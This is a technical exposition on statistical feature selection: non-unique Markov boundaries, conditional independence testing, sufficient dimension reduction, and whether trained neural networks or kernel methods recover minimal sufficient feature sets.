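Wang and Wang mention work by Ein-Dor and colleagues that compared gene sets for predicting breast cancer survival. Several sets predicted survival nearly equally well, and Wang and Wang take each of them to be a Markov boundary, but similar predictive value isn't enough to show this. Two sets with the same score may each contain half of the information, as X₁ and X₂ do when Y = X₁ + X₂, and then neither is a Markov boundary. To find out, one would have to combine the sets and check whether the prediction improves.

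Researchers often call a selection method unstable if it picks different features from different samples of the same population. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos point out that this is unfair when several boundaries are correct, because even a perfect method that returns only one of them could return a different one each time.

### What a little noise does

Wang and Wang prove that when exact redundancy produces several Markov boundaries, a small disturbance can leave only one, and the choice of disturbance determines which one. Suppose M₀ is any of these boundaries, and each feature outside it has its value replaced, with a small probability ε, by a random value unrelated to anything else. M₀ is then the only boundary, however small ε is. This noise strictly reduces any information a disturbed feature has about Y, so a set that relied on such a feature can no longer be as informative about Y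 as M₀.

In the copied-column example, disturbing X₂ leaves {1} as the only boundary, and disturbing X₁ leaves {2}. If we disturb both columns independently, the boundary is {1, 2}, because two imperfect readings give more information than one. These three tables have different boundaries, but they can be so similar that we couldn't tell them apart with any realistic sample.

This has consequences for anyone who wants to put a number on how strongly one variable influences another. Wang and Wang ask for a measure of the strength of the causal arrow from X₁ to Y that meets four conditions:

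- The joint distribution of the variables determines it.
- It is zero if Y has a unique boundary and X₁ is not in it.
- If Y has a unique boundary and X₁ is in it, the strength is at least the information that X₁ adds to the rest of the boundary.
- It changes continuously with the distribution, so that a tiny change in the distribution can't make it jump.

They prove that no measure meets all four if X₁ belongs to some but not all of the boundaries. Suppose X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same fair coin flip. If we add a little noise to X₂, the unique boundary is {1}, so the strength of X₁ must be at least one bit. If we add the noise to X₁ instead, the unique boundary is {2}, so the strength of X₁ must be zero. Both noisy distributions approach the original as the noise level ε shrinks, so a continuous measure would have to be both at least one bit and zero there.

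A researcher could avoid this problem by dropping the first condition and running an experiment that sets X₁ and X₂ separately. This is easy to do with a trained model. For the models f_w in the copied column example, comparing the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in x₁ is enough to find w, which the data distribution does not determine.

When no experiment is possible, Wang and Wang suggest reporting all the candidate explanations without estimating the strength of each. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* uses TIE* to extract the boundaries for survival over each period and estimates the effects, but only as ranges. Interpreting those ranges causally still requires assuming that the study measured every common cause.

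### Features that are almost copies

In real tables, near-copies are probably more common than exact ones, and the minimal set may then be unique but very hard to find. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ = 0.99. Once we know X₂, the best linear prediction of X₁ leaves a variance of

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.

Only this remaining 2 percent can tell us about the effect of X₁ separately from that of X₂. In a linear regression on both features, with n rows and noise variance σ², the estimated coefficient of X₁ has a variance of about

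σ² / (n(1 − ρ²)).

At correlation 0.99, estimating the coefficients with the same precision takes 1/0.0199, or about fifty, times as many rows as with uncorrelated features. With 100 rows and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.1 for uncorrelated features and 0.71 at correlation 0.99. If the true coefficients are 1 and 0, estimates of 0.3 for X₁ and 0.7 for X₂ would not be unusual at that correlation. It takes about 5,000 rows to bring the standard error back to 0.1. At correlation 0.999, the same precision takes about five hundred times as many rows as with uncorrelated features.

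If Y = X₁ + noise and we predict with 0.99·X₂ instead of X₁, the mean squared error rises by the same 0.0199, from 1 to 1.0199. Because this difference is so small, the right feature is hard to identify from data, and the choice hardly matters for prediction. But the choice can matter a great deal for what the model does when x₁ and x₂ take very different values.

### Testing without a linear model

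The fifty-fold figure assumes that we know the effects are linear. Without any such assumption, the problem is much harder. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether Y is independent of X₁ given X₂, when X₂ is continuous. A test is valid at the 5 percent level if it reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time under every distribution in which Y and X₁ are conditionally independent. They proved that, at every sample size, such a test also reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time under every distribution in which Y and X₁ are conditionally dependent. A valid test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5 percent of the time.

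Their proof hides X₁ inside X₂. Say a row has x₁ = 0.83 and x₂ = 0.4172. Change x₂ to 0.417283, which moves it by less than one part in ten thousand. Anyone who knows the scheme can now read x₁ from the last two digits of x₂, so x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known, and conditional independence holds. The data look almost the same as before. A test that often reported dependence in the original data would therefore often report it here as well, where that answer is wrong. (The full proof uses binary digits and adds noise so that all the variables have densities. It also has to deal with tests that look for particular digits, which it does by considering many different ways to hide x₁.)

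The result covers many of the tests needed for feature selection. It still holds when Y takes only the values 0 and 1, and in that case mean-sufficient sets and Markov blankets are the same. So when the features we condition on are continuous, we can't test mean-sufficiency without further assumptions either.

Nobody expects the distant digits of one real measurement to encode another, and reasonable assumptions can rule this out. Shah and Peters discuss three ways to make testing possible again.

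The first is for X₂ to take only a few values, so that we can split the rows by its value and run an ordinary independence test in each group. The groups soon become too small as we condition on more features. Peña and colleagues describe a common rule that such tests need at least five rows per degree of freedom. When all the variables are yes-or-no, conditioning on ten features gives 2¹⁰ degrees of freedom, so we need 5,120 rows, and conditioning on twenty takes more than five million.

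The second is to know the distribution of X₁ given X₂, perhaps because an experimenter assigned X₁ at random, but for most tabular datasets we don't know this distribution.

The third is to assume that we can predict both X₁ and Y from X₂ reasonably well. Shah and Peters fit one regression for each and multiply the two prediction errors in every row. Under conditional independence these products average to zero, so an average far from zero is evidence of dependence. They call the statistic the *generalised covariance measure*. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is approximately right if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Because only the product has to shrink this fast, each regression can learn fairly slowly.

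This test misses dependence that averages to zero. For example, if Y is 1 when exactly one of the two fair coins comes up heads, the covariance between Y and the first coin is 1/4 when the second coin is tails and −1/4 when it is heads. The average is zero, so the generalised covariance measure does not detect the dependence, although both coins are strongly relevant. Splitting the rows by the second coin would reveal it.

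The theorem still applies when we compare prediction errors on new data. Suppose a model that uses all the features has a lower error than a model that uses only the set S. S might be insufficient, or there might be a better model of S that nobody has fitted, such as one that uses the hidden digits. The error of a fitted model gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible error. To conclude from the comparison that S is insufficient, we have to assume that the fitted model of S is close to the best one.

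## What changes when combinations of features are allowed?

A minimal sufficient set can contain every column of a table even when a single number computed from those columns would be enough. Suppose a school adds up twenty exam marks to get a student's final result Y, and any combination of marks can occur. Changing one mark changes the total, so the only sufficient set contains all twenty. But the total alone is enough to determine Y.

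Statisticians use *sufficient dimension reduction* to find totals like this one. They keep k linear combinations of the d features, rather than k of the features themselves. The combinations are written B′X, where B is a d × k matrix. Each column of B contains the weights for one combination, and each row contains one feature's weights across all the combinations. For the exam marks, B is a single column of twenty ones. Strobl and Visweswaran describe the search for a Markov boundary as the special case in which features can only be kept or dropped.

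B is never unique. The total and twice the total are equally informative, and so are the pairs (X₁, X₂) and (X₁ + X₂, X₁ − X₂). Equivalent choices like these have the same *span*, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding the columns of B. The theory is therefore about subspaces, such as a line through the origin for one combination or a plane through the origin for two.

### The central subspace and the central mean subspace

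The subspace spanned by the columns of B is sufficient for the distribution of Y if Y is independent of X given B′X, and sufficient for the mean if E[Y | X] = E[Y | B′X]. These conditions correspond to Markov blankets and mean-sufficient sets, respectively. The *central subspace* is the intersection of all subspaces that are sufficient for the distribution, if that intersection is also sufficient. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, credit this definition to Cook's work in the 1990s. They define the *central mean subspace* the same way, using sufficiency for the mean.

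Both definitions are modeled on that of a least set, so each subspace is unique if it exists. Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) mentions the alternative of choosing a sufficient subspace with the fewest dimensions. At least one such subspace always exists, because the whole space is sufficient, but there may be several.

The central subspace for the mean lies inside the one for the distribution when both exist. In the earlier example Y = X₁ + X₂·e, with independent normal features, the central mean subspace is the line along the first axis and the central subspace is the whole plane. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025) gives a general version in which the mean depends on one combination of features and the noise on another.

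Cook and Li also point out that a one-to-one transformation of Y leaves the central subspace unchanged but can change the central mean subspace. Suppose Y in this example is the logarithm of a person's income, and e is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Income itself is exp(Y), and its mean is

E[exp(Y) | X] = exp(X₁) · (exp(X₂) + exp(−X₂)) / 2,

which depends on both features. So the least mean-sufficient set is {1} for log income and {1, 2} for income. Before asking which features predict the mean of a target, we have to decide on the scale of the target.

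The central subspace can also be built by combining the central mean subspaces of different functions of Y, according to a theorem that Nagler and colleagues cite from Yin and Li (2011), *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators*. Finitely many functions are enough. In the income example, exp(Y) alone gives the whole plane.

### When a smallest subspace exists

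For sets of features, the proof of uniqueness mixed the coordinates of two inputs. For subspaces we can use repeated projection instead. Write m(x) for E[Y | X = x], and suppose that two lines in the plane, the horizontal axis and the diagonal, are each sufficient for the mean. Moving a point to its projection on either line then leaves m unchanged. Starting from (4, 0) and projecting onto the two lines in turn gives

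(4, 0) → (2, 2) → (2, 0) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → …

The points approach (0, 0), so m(4, 0) = m(0, 0) if m is continuous. The same holds from any other starting point, so m is constant. The intersection of the two lines, which contains only the zero vector, is therefore sufficient. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, prove the general result this way for any ball on which X has a positive density. They first average m over tiny neighbourhoods, so m doesn't have to be continuous.

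The result extends from one ball to the whole support if the support is open and convex. The straight line between any two inputs with the same projection onto the intersection then stays inside the support, and small overlapping balls cover the line. Since m can't change from one ball to the next, it has the same value at both ends. Cook and Li give an open, convex domain as a sufficient condition for a central mean subspace, and Cook had earlier used convex support for the central subspace.

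Convexity is stronger than necessary, but the condition Portier and Delyon propose, both in that paper and in *Optimal transformation* (2013), is too weak. They claim that it is enough for X to have a density whose support has a boundary of zero volume. Peters's example of two separate clusters meets this condition, yet each axis is sufficient for the mean and their intersection is not. The proof correctly shows that m is constant on every small ball, but the constant is about 10 in one cluster and about 0 in the other.

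A connected support is not always enough either. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have the same sign whenever X₃ is negative, but can take any values when X₃ is positive. The two clusters where X₃ is negative are connected through the region where X₃ is positive. Let m be |x₃| times the common sign when x₃ is negative, and zero otherwise. Features 1 and 3 together determine m, and so do features 2 and 3, but feature 3 alone does not. The projection argument works when every two inputs with the same projection onto the intersection are connected by a path inside the support along which that projection stays constant.

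A table with finitely many possible rows can lack a central subspace for another reason. Let X₁ and X₂ be yes-or-no features, coded 0 or 1, for which all four combinations occur. Then X₁ + 2X₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and X₁ + 3X₂ takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, so either sum identifies the row. Each sum is therefore sufficient for every target, but the lines along (1, 2) and (1, 3) share only the zero vector. So there is no central subspace unless Y is independent of the pair (X₁, X₂), even though every target has a least sufficient set of features here.

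The same trick works for any finite table with two or more columns, because almost any choice of weights gives every row its own number. Strobl and Visweswaran mention a result in Cook's textbook for discrete distributions with connected support, but that result can't hold for finite tables under the definition above. This is a serious restriction because many practical tables consist largely of categories and counts.

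### Copies, and shares that add up to one

Copying a feature means the minimal sufficient subspace is no longer unique, as was true of the minimal sufficient set. Suppose X₂ = X₁ and Y = X₁ + noise. A combination with weights b₁ and b₂ equals (b₁ + b₂)·X₁, so it is sufficient unless b₁ + b₂ = 0. The lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are therefore all sufficient, but any two of them share only the zero vector, which is not sufficient. Allowing combinations increases the ambiguity from two minimal sets of features to infinitely many sufficient lines.

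A whole class of real data has the same problem. Microbiome studies often record what share of the bacteria in a sample belongs to each group, and the shares add up to one. Any one share can be dropped, because it is one minus the rest. Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, prove that the intersection of all sufficient subspaces then contains only the zero vector. (Their statement covers any target, but if Y is independent of X, the zero vector is sufficient after all.)

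They repair the definition by restricting which combinations are allowed. Each new variable must also be a share, formed by dividing the old shares among fewer categories. Suppose there are three shares and Y = X₃ + noise. Without the restriction, the lines along (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are both sufficient, because X₁ + X₂ = 1 − X₃. With the restriction, every allowed subspace contains the direction (1, 1, 1), because X₁ + X₂ + X₃ always equals one. Adding this direction to either line gives the same plane, which corresponds to merging the first two shares and keeping the third.

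This plane is unique, but the sets {3} and {1, 2} are both still minimal. So we can identify the subspace without knowing which of the original features Y depends on.

Nagler and colleagues consider the possible lack of a central subspace a conceptual difficulty with little practical relevance, because some sufficient subspace always exists. That is fair for prediction or low-dimensional plots, but the main difficulty in naming the features that carry the information is choosing between equally good subspaces.

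### Reading features from a subspace

When a central mean subspace does exist, it determines the least sufficient set. A set S of features is mean-sufficient exactly when the central mean subspace lies inside the subspace of vectors that are zero outside S. If S is mean-sufficient, the containment holds because keeping the features in S is a linear reduction, and the central mean subspace lies inside every sufficient one. Conversely, if the containment holds, S is mean-sufficient because adding directions to a sufficient subspace never makes it insufficient.

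Let the columns of B form a basis of the central mean subspace. We can leave out feature i exactly when row i of B contains only zeros, so the least sufficient set consists of the features with non-zero rows. The choice of basis doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every row by the same invertible matrix, which can't turn a non-zero row into zeros.

If m is differentiable, we can also find the subspace from its gradients. The gradient ∇m(x) lists the slopes of m with respect to each feature at x. If X has a positive density everywhere, a subspace W is sufficient for the mean exactly when m is constant in every direction perpendicular to W. This means that every gradient is perpendicular to those directions, and so lies in W. The smallest such W is the span of all the gradients.

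Take

m(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², with ∇m(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂) · (1, 1).

Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so the central mean subspace is one line. Both entries are non-zero, so the least sufficient set contains both features. The gradients of x₁² + x₂² are (2x₁, 2x₂), which span the whole plane, so this function has the same least sufficient set but requires two combinations instead of one. The number of combinations required can never exceed the number of features in the least sufficient set, and for the twenty exam marks one combination is enough.

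The set and the subspace respond differently when we describe the same inputs in another way:

| Change to the features | Least sufficient set | Central mean subspace |
|---|---|---|
| New units for each column | Same features | Same dimension, with rescaled rows |
| Logarithm of each column | Same features | Dimension can change |
| Sums and differences of columns | Number of features can change | Same dimension, in the new coordinates |

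In the second row, the mean is m(x) = x₁·x₂, with both features positive. Its gradient, (x₂, x₁), points in different directions at different inputs, so the subspace is a plane. In terms of the logarithms z₁ = log x₁ and z₂ = log x₂, the mean is exp(z₁ + z₂), and a single line is enough. In the third row, the mean is (x₁ + x₂)². Replacing the features with u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ turns it into u², which needs only one feature instead of two.

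There is a good reason to prefer columns such as age and blood pressure to their sum and difference. But if the columns are two coordinates on a map, someone chose the axes, and rotating the map by 45 degrees would change the number of features in the least set.

Standard software practice can introduce such a change without anyone intending it. Cook and Li, like most researchers in this field, first transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. This mixes the columns. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, and X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. In the usual standardised features Z₁ and Z₂,

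X₁ − E[X₁] = 0.949·Z₁ + 0.316·Z₂.

Both rows are non-zero in the new coordinates, although Y needs only X₁. Cook and Li show that if Z = A′X + b with A invertible, multiplying each basis vector for Z by A converts it back to one for X. The feature list has to come from the rows of the converted basis.

### The expected gradient outer product

To find the span of infinitely many gradients, we can combine them into one matrix,

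M = E[∇m(X) ∇m(X)′],

called the *expected gradient outer product*. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of the slope for feature i times the slope for feature j. Kapla, Fertl and Bura (2021), in *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks*, give a short proof that M spans the central mean subspace. To see why, take any direction v. Then

v′Mv = E[(v′∇m(X))²],

the average squared slope of m along v. It is zero only if m is flat along v at almost every input. So the directions that M maps to zero are exactly those we can ignore, and the columns of M span the rest.

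For (x₁ + x₂)², the outer product of the gradient at x is 4(x₁ + x₂)² in all four entries. If X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, the average of (X₁ + X₂)² is 2, so

M = | 8  8 |
  | 8  8 |

Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (16, 16), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 16. Multiplying M by (1, −1) gives (0, 0). If the table also had irrelevant columns, they would only add rows and columns of zeros to M.

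The diagonal of M alone gives the least sufficient set, since entry i is the average squared slope for feature i and is zero exactly when m does not depend on that feature. Counting the combinations also requires the other entries. For x₁² + x₂², M has 4 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so two independent directions have eigenvalue 4.

The gradients have to be multiplied by themselves before they are averaged, because squares can't cancel. Without this step, positive and negative slopes cancel, and the average of 2(X₁ + X₂) here is zero.

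A feature that affects m strongly, but only for one input in a million, has a non-zero entry that is probably too small to detect. If one column copies another, M isn't defined, because calculating the slope for either feature alone would require inputs where the two features differ, and those never occur.

In practice m is unknown, so its gradients must be estimated from data. One approach is to fit a separate linear regression around each of many inputs, using only nearby rows, and take the coefficients as the gradient at that input. Kapla and colleagues differentiate a trained neural network instead. Either way, the averaged matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues estimate the subspace.

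### Sliced inverse regression

*Sliced inverse regression*, an older method that Li introduced in 1991, uses no gradients and reverses the roles of X and Y. It sorts the rows by Y, cuts them into slices, and computes the average standardised input in each slice. Its estimate is the main directions in which these averages vary. If Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise with independent standard normal features, slices with high Y have averages such as (0.8, 0.8) and those with low Y such as (−0.8, −0.8). The averages all lie on the line along (1, 1), so the method finds the right direction, and it takes very little computation.

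Now let Y = (X₁ + X₂)². In the slice where Y is near 4, the sum X₁ + X₂ is near 2 in half of the rows and near −2 in the other half. The average input is (0, 0) in this slice and in every other, so the method finds nothing, however many rows there are. Li, Zha and Chiaromonte (2005) give the general version of this example and point out that ordinary least squares fails in the same way. The gradient outer product handles this function easily.

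Comparing variances reveals the direction (1, 1), because the sum X₁ + X₂ has variance 2 overall but variance 4 in the slice where Y is near 4. *Sliced average variance estimation*, by Cook and Weisberg, uses such differences, but it relies on a further assumption about how the features vary together. Portier and Delyon consider the two methods' combined assumptions very close to requiring normally distributed features.

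Both methods assume the *linearity condition*, which requires the average of X given B′X to be a linear function of B′X. Normal features satisfy it. Suppose instead that X₁ is standard normal, X₂ is X₁² plus independent normal noise, and Y = X₁. The condition fails because the average of X₂ given X₁ is X₁². Feature 1 alone determines Y, and the density is positive everywhere, so the central mean subspace is the first axis. But the average inputs in the slices near Y = −2, 0 and 2 are (−2, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 4). These points do not lie on a line, so sliced inverse regression returns the whole plane, and feature 2 appears in the list.

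Nobody can check the condition directly because it involves the unknown subspace. Cook and Li are more optimistic and cite work by Hall and Li that found it approximately true in many problems with many features. Approximate truth may be good enough for a plot, but it is less reassuring for a list of features, because a small violation is enough to make a zero row non-zero.

Even when the condition holds, sliced inverse regression can return directions that have no effect on the mean, because it targets the central subspace. Suppose Y = X₁ + exp(X₂)·e, where e is standard normal noise. Very high and very low values of Y mostly come from rows with large X₂, so the average of X₂ also varies across slices. Cook and Li showed that least squares and another method, principal Hessian directions, return only directions in the central mean subspace under suitable conditions. The choice between these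 methods depends on whether the spread of Y matters.

### How fast the subspace can be estimated

Gradient-based methods can find the whole subspace under weaker conditions, but their guarantees have usually been worse. For sliced inverse regression, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of rows, so quadrupling the rows halves the error. For earlier gradient methods, the guaranteed rate generally slows as the number of directions grows.

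Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, obtain the n^(−1/2) rate while still finding the whole subspace. They use Stein's lemma, a fact about normal variables. If Z is normal with mean θ and independent coordinates of variance h², then

E[m(Z)·(Z − θ)] = h² E[∇m(Z)].

The left side is an average we can estimate from inputs and targets without fitting m. For m(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², the right side is 2h²(θ₁ + θ₂)·(1, 1). At θ = (0, 0) it is zero, so it fails in the same way as least squares. At θ = (1, 0) it is 2h²·(1, 1), which points in the right direction.

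Yuan and colleagues draw many centres θ at random. For each one, they reweight the rows to resemble a sample from a normal distribution centred at θ, then estimate the smoothed gradient there. They make two estimates per centre from separate rows, so that the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, and multiply them. Averaging these products over the centres gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors estimate the subspace.

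The reweighting requires the density of X, which the theorem assumes is known and positive everywhere. One could estimate this density from a large number of rows where Y is missing, but density estimation is difficult in many dimensions.

The error bound also contains a factor that depends on d, the number of features. When the features are independent standard normal and m is a polynomial of degree at most r, this factor grows like dʳ, ignoring logarithmic factors. For r = 2, doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by four, and bringing it back down takes sixteen times as many rows. Because this is an upper bound, fewer rows may be enough. Yuan and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of rows needed by methods that use only averages of Y times some function of X. It grows like d^(r/2), so for r = 2 it doubles when the number of features doubles.

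### Getting zeros in the rows

An estimated subspace almost never has a row of exact zeros. If the true direction is (1, 1, 0), an estimate might be (0.98, 1.03, 0.02), which contains all three features by the row criterion. These small errors don't affect prediction much, but they make the estimate useless as a list of features. Someone has to decide whether 0.02 is a small effect or an estimation error, and that decision depends on the sample size and on how closely the third feature is correlated with the others.

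One remedy is to estimate the subspace first and then look for a basis with many zeros, as Li did in 2007. Ahmad, Portier and Stupfler (2024), in *Nearest-neighbor LASSO logistic regression for the gradient*, introduce the zeros earlier, when estimating the gradients, for targets that are 0 or 1. They fit a logistic regression to the rows nearest each of several inputs, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, known as the LASSO, that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then average the outer products of these sparse gradients and take the leading eigenvectors as before.

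They report that this can handle several dozen features with 1,000 rows, where an unpenalised local fit would have too few neighbouring rows to be stable. However, their theory shows only that a coefficient has a positive probability of being exactly zero when the true slope is zero. A non-zero slope at any one input puts a feature in the list, so irrelevant features can get in more easily as the number of inputs grows. They choose the number of directions that best classifies held-out rows. To their surprise, this improved accuracy even when they knew the true number, so the number that predicts best need not be the dimension of the central subspace.

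The penalty depends on the coordinates. The directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but the sums of their absolute entries are 1 and 1.42, so the penalty is lower for the direction that uses a single feature. If the inputs were rotated, the penalty would favour a different direction. A researcher who uses this penalty has already assumed that the original columns are the right units for an explanation.

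Ruan and colleagues make that assumption part of the model. They study predictors of the form f(β₁x₁, …, β_d x_d), which can rescale each feature or remove it by setting its weight to zero, and contrast them with predictors of the form f(Ux), where U is a matrix that can mix features. The first form suits tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, and its non-zero weights give a list of features. For the twenty exam marks, though, that list would have twenty entries, while a matrix U with a single row of ones would be enough.

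## Does training recover the minimal sufficient set?

A neural network's first layer also replaces the features with linear combinations of them. Training adjusts the weights to make predictions accurate, and predicting the mean accurately requires only the central mean subspace, so the trained weights might span that subspace. Similarly, a model with one weight per feature might end up using only the minimal sufficient set.

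### The first layer of a neural network

Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, prove a result of this kind for networks of the form f(x) = g(B′x), where B has k columns and g is an ordinary network of ReLU units, which output positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Their main theorem assumes that the mean of Y is bounded and varies fairly smoothly with the features, and that k equals the true dimension of the central mean subspace (the *rank restriction*). It also assumes *sharpness*, which means that any k-dimensional subspace clearly different from the central mean subspace loses a clear amount of information about the mean of Y.

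To prove this, let ν² be the variance of the noise in Y. By sharpness, a network with the wrong subspace has a mean squared error of at least ν² + t for some positive t, however flexible g is. With the right subspace, a large enough g brings the error below ν² + t/4. The network with the lowest expected error therefore has the right subspace.

The theorem relies heavily on the sharpness assumption. If X₂ copies X₁ and Y = X₁ + noise, the lines along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are far apart, but neither loses any information, so the assumption fails. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the target subspace is unique. Xu and Yu also prove that the network with the lowest training error approaches the right subspace as the number of rows grows. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent, the usual way of training, finds such a network.

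In practice k is unknown. Without the rank restriction, Xu and Yu's guarantee is only that the learned subspace contains the central mean subspace, and it can be larger. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, both features lie between 0 and 1, and the first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1.

Neither h₁ nor h₂ is ever negative, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged, and the next layer can compute (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 = x₁. The first-layer weights span the whole plane, although the output depends only on x₁. A feature with non-zero weights in the first layer may therefore have no effect on the model's output.

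The result grew out of a small experiment with ten independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, and Y = (X₁ − 2X₂)³ plus a little noise. Xu and Yu limited the rank of the first layer to q, for each q from 1 to 10. The true direction always lay almost inside the learned subspace. At q = 10 this means little, since ten directions normally span all ten dimensions. But the direction with the largest first-layer weights was also close to the true one for every q, which is more informative because it shows that training concentrated the weights in the right direction even when the rank limit didn't require it.

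In their larger simulations, Xu and Yu gave the network the true k and measured error as the distance between the estimated and true subspaces. For a target that combined three directions in six features and included a sudden jump, the network's average error fell from 0.639 with 200 rows to 0.248 with 500 and 0.075 with 1,000. With 1,000 rows, sliced inverse regression had an error of 1.652, close to the roughly 1.73 expected from a random three-dimensional subspace.

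The network did not always have the lowest error. For Y = log(X₁ + X₁X₂) + noise with 200 rows, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the network's error from 0.296 to 1.197. The error of sliced average variance estimation rose only from 0.319 to 0.367.

Xu and Yu also predicted the next day's temperatures in Seoul from 21 features, choosing k by cross-validation. The restricted network had an average test error of 0.602, compared with 0.774 for an ordinary one. However, the average k was 19.6, so the better predictions did not come from finding a small sufficient subspace.

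### One weight per feature

Training the model of Ruan and colleagues, f(β₁x₁, …, β_d x_d), means choosing f and the weights β together to minimise

E[(Y − f(β₁X₁, …, β_d X_d))²] + λ‖f‖².

The penalty ‖f‖² is larger for rougher functions, and λ sets its weight. A *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, determines which functions count as rough.

Ruan and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, every *global minimiser* (a choice of weights with the lowest possible objective) gives non-zero weights to exactly the features in the least sufficient set. The result requires that a least sufficient set exists, that the irrelevant features vary, that E[Y | X] is not zero everywhere, and that the relevant features, as a group, are independent of the irrelevant ones.

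The relevant features keep their weights because dropping one raises the squared error by a fixed amount, and a small enough penalty falls by less than that. This half of the proof doesn't use independence.

If an irrelevant feature is independent of the relevant ones, a model can drop it without increasing its error or penalty. Suppose x₁ is relevant, x₂ is irrelevant, and f uses both. Fixing x₂ at a constant c leaves a function of x₁ alone. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, the error of f is the average of the errors of these functions over all values of c, so at least one of them does as well as f. Its penalty is the same as f's, because fixing x₂ only shifts f.

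If the features are correlated, the argument breaks down, because each value of X₂ then comes with its own distribution of X₁. Ridge regression, which fits a linear model and penalises the sum of the squared weights, shows what can happen. Suppose Y = X₁ exactly, and X₁ and X₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Even with unlimited data, the weight on X₂ is

λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

The weight on X₂ is zero when ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the model is 0.725·x₁ + 0.225·x₂, because sharing the weight between two correlated features lowers the penalty. The least sufficient set is {1}, but the model's dependence set is {1, 2}. As λ shrinks, the weight on X₂ gets smaller but never reaches zero.

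Ridge regression is a different model from Ruan and colleagues', and they leave open whether theirs needs independent features. But assuming independence excludes the hard case, where the unneeded columns are correlated with the needed ones. Most real tables have such correlations, and they make feature selection difficult. Reweighting the rows can imitate independent features, but only if the distribution of X is known.

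### Where training can get stuck

The objective can have many local minima, so a training algorithm may never find a global minimum. Ruan and colleagues therefore also study *stationary points*, where no small change in the weights lowers the objective to first order. If the irrelevant features are jointly normal and independent of the relevant ones, then every stationary point with any predictive value gives the irrelevant features zero weight, for every positive λ. This is because raising the weight on a normal noise feature has the same effect as adding fresh noise to the input of f.

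Whether the relevant features get any weight depends on the kernel. The Laplace kernel in this work is exp(−Σ|x_i − x_i′|), and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−Σ(x_i − x_i′)²). Suppose E[Y] = 0 and all the weights are zero. With the Laplace kernel, the derivative of the objective as the weight on feature i rises from zero is

(1/λ) · E[Y Y′ |X_i − X_i′|],

where X_i′ and Y′ come from a second, independent row. This is negative whenever feature i has a *main effect*, meaning that it changes the mean of Y by itself. Giving the feature some weight then lowers the objective. With the Gaussian kernel the first derivative is always zero, and the next term depends on E[Y Y′ (X_i − X_i′)²], which equals −2(E[Y X_i])². It is zero unless the effect has a linear part.

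For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X² − 2/3. Then Y is 1/3 when X is −1 or 1, and −2/3 when X is 0, and its correlation with X is zero.

| Values of X and X′ | Probability | Y·Y′ | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1, in either order | 2/9 | 1/9 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 and either end, in either order | 4/9 | −2/9 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal | 3/9 | positive | 0 | 0 |

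With plain distances, the average is 4/81 − 8/81 = −4/81, so the Laplace kernel detects the feature. With squared distances, it is 8/81 − 8/81 = 0, so the Gaussian kernel does not detect it. Both kernels can approximate essentially any function, so flexibility doesn't explain the difference.

Both kernels can miss pure interactions. If the two fair coins from earlier are coded as 1 and −1 and Y = X₁X₂, neither coin has a main effect, so at zero weights neither kernel's derivative favors adding either one. If X₂ already has some weight, X₁ becomes useful, and with the Laplace kernel and a small λ, the derivative with respect to X₁'s weight is negative. Ruan and colleagues prove this for relevant features that are independent of each other and for weights in a bounded region. All their results assume unlimited data and describe the objective, not the path of a training algorithm.

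### The average gradient outer product

Another way to look for the subspace is to examine the slopes of the trained model. The expected gradient outer product, introduced above, averages the products of the slopes of E[Y | X]. The *average gradient outer product*, or AGOP, uses the slopes of a trained model f at the n training inputs instead:

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)′.

According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2024 that the AGOP of a neural network correlates highly with the covariance of the network's weights throughout training. They used this observation to design *recursive feature machines*, which give kernel methods a way to learn features. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) writes the procedure as a loop:

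1. Fit a kernel regression that measures the distance between two inputs as √((x − x′)′A(x − x′)), with A at first usually the identity matrix.
2. Compute G for the fitted model.
3. Replace A by a power of G, commonly the square root, and start again.

In practice, *xRFM* (2025), which develops the method for tables, keeps the round with the best predictions on validation data.

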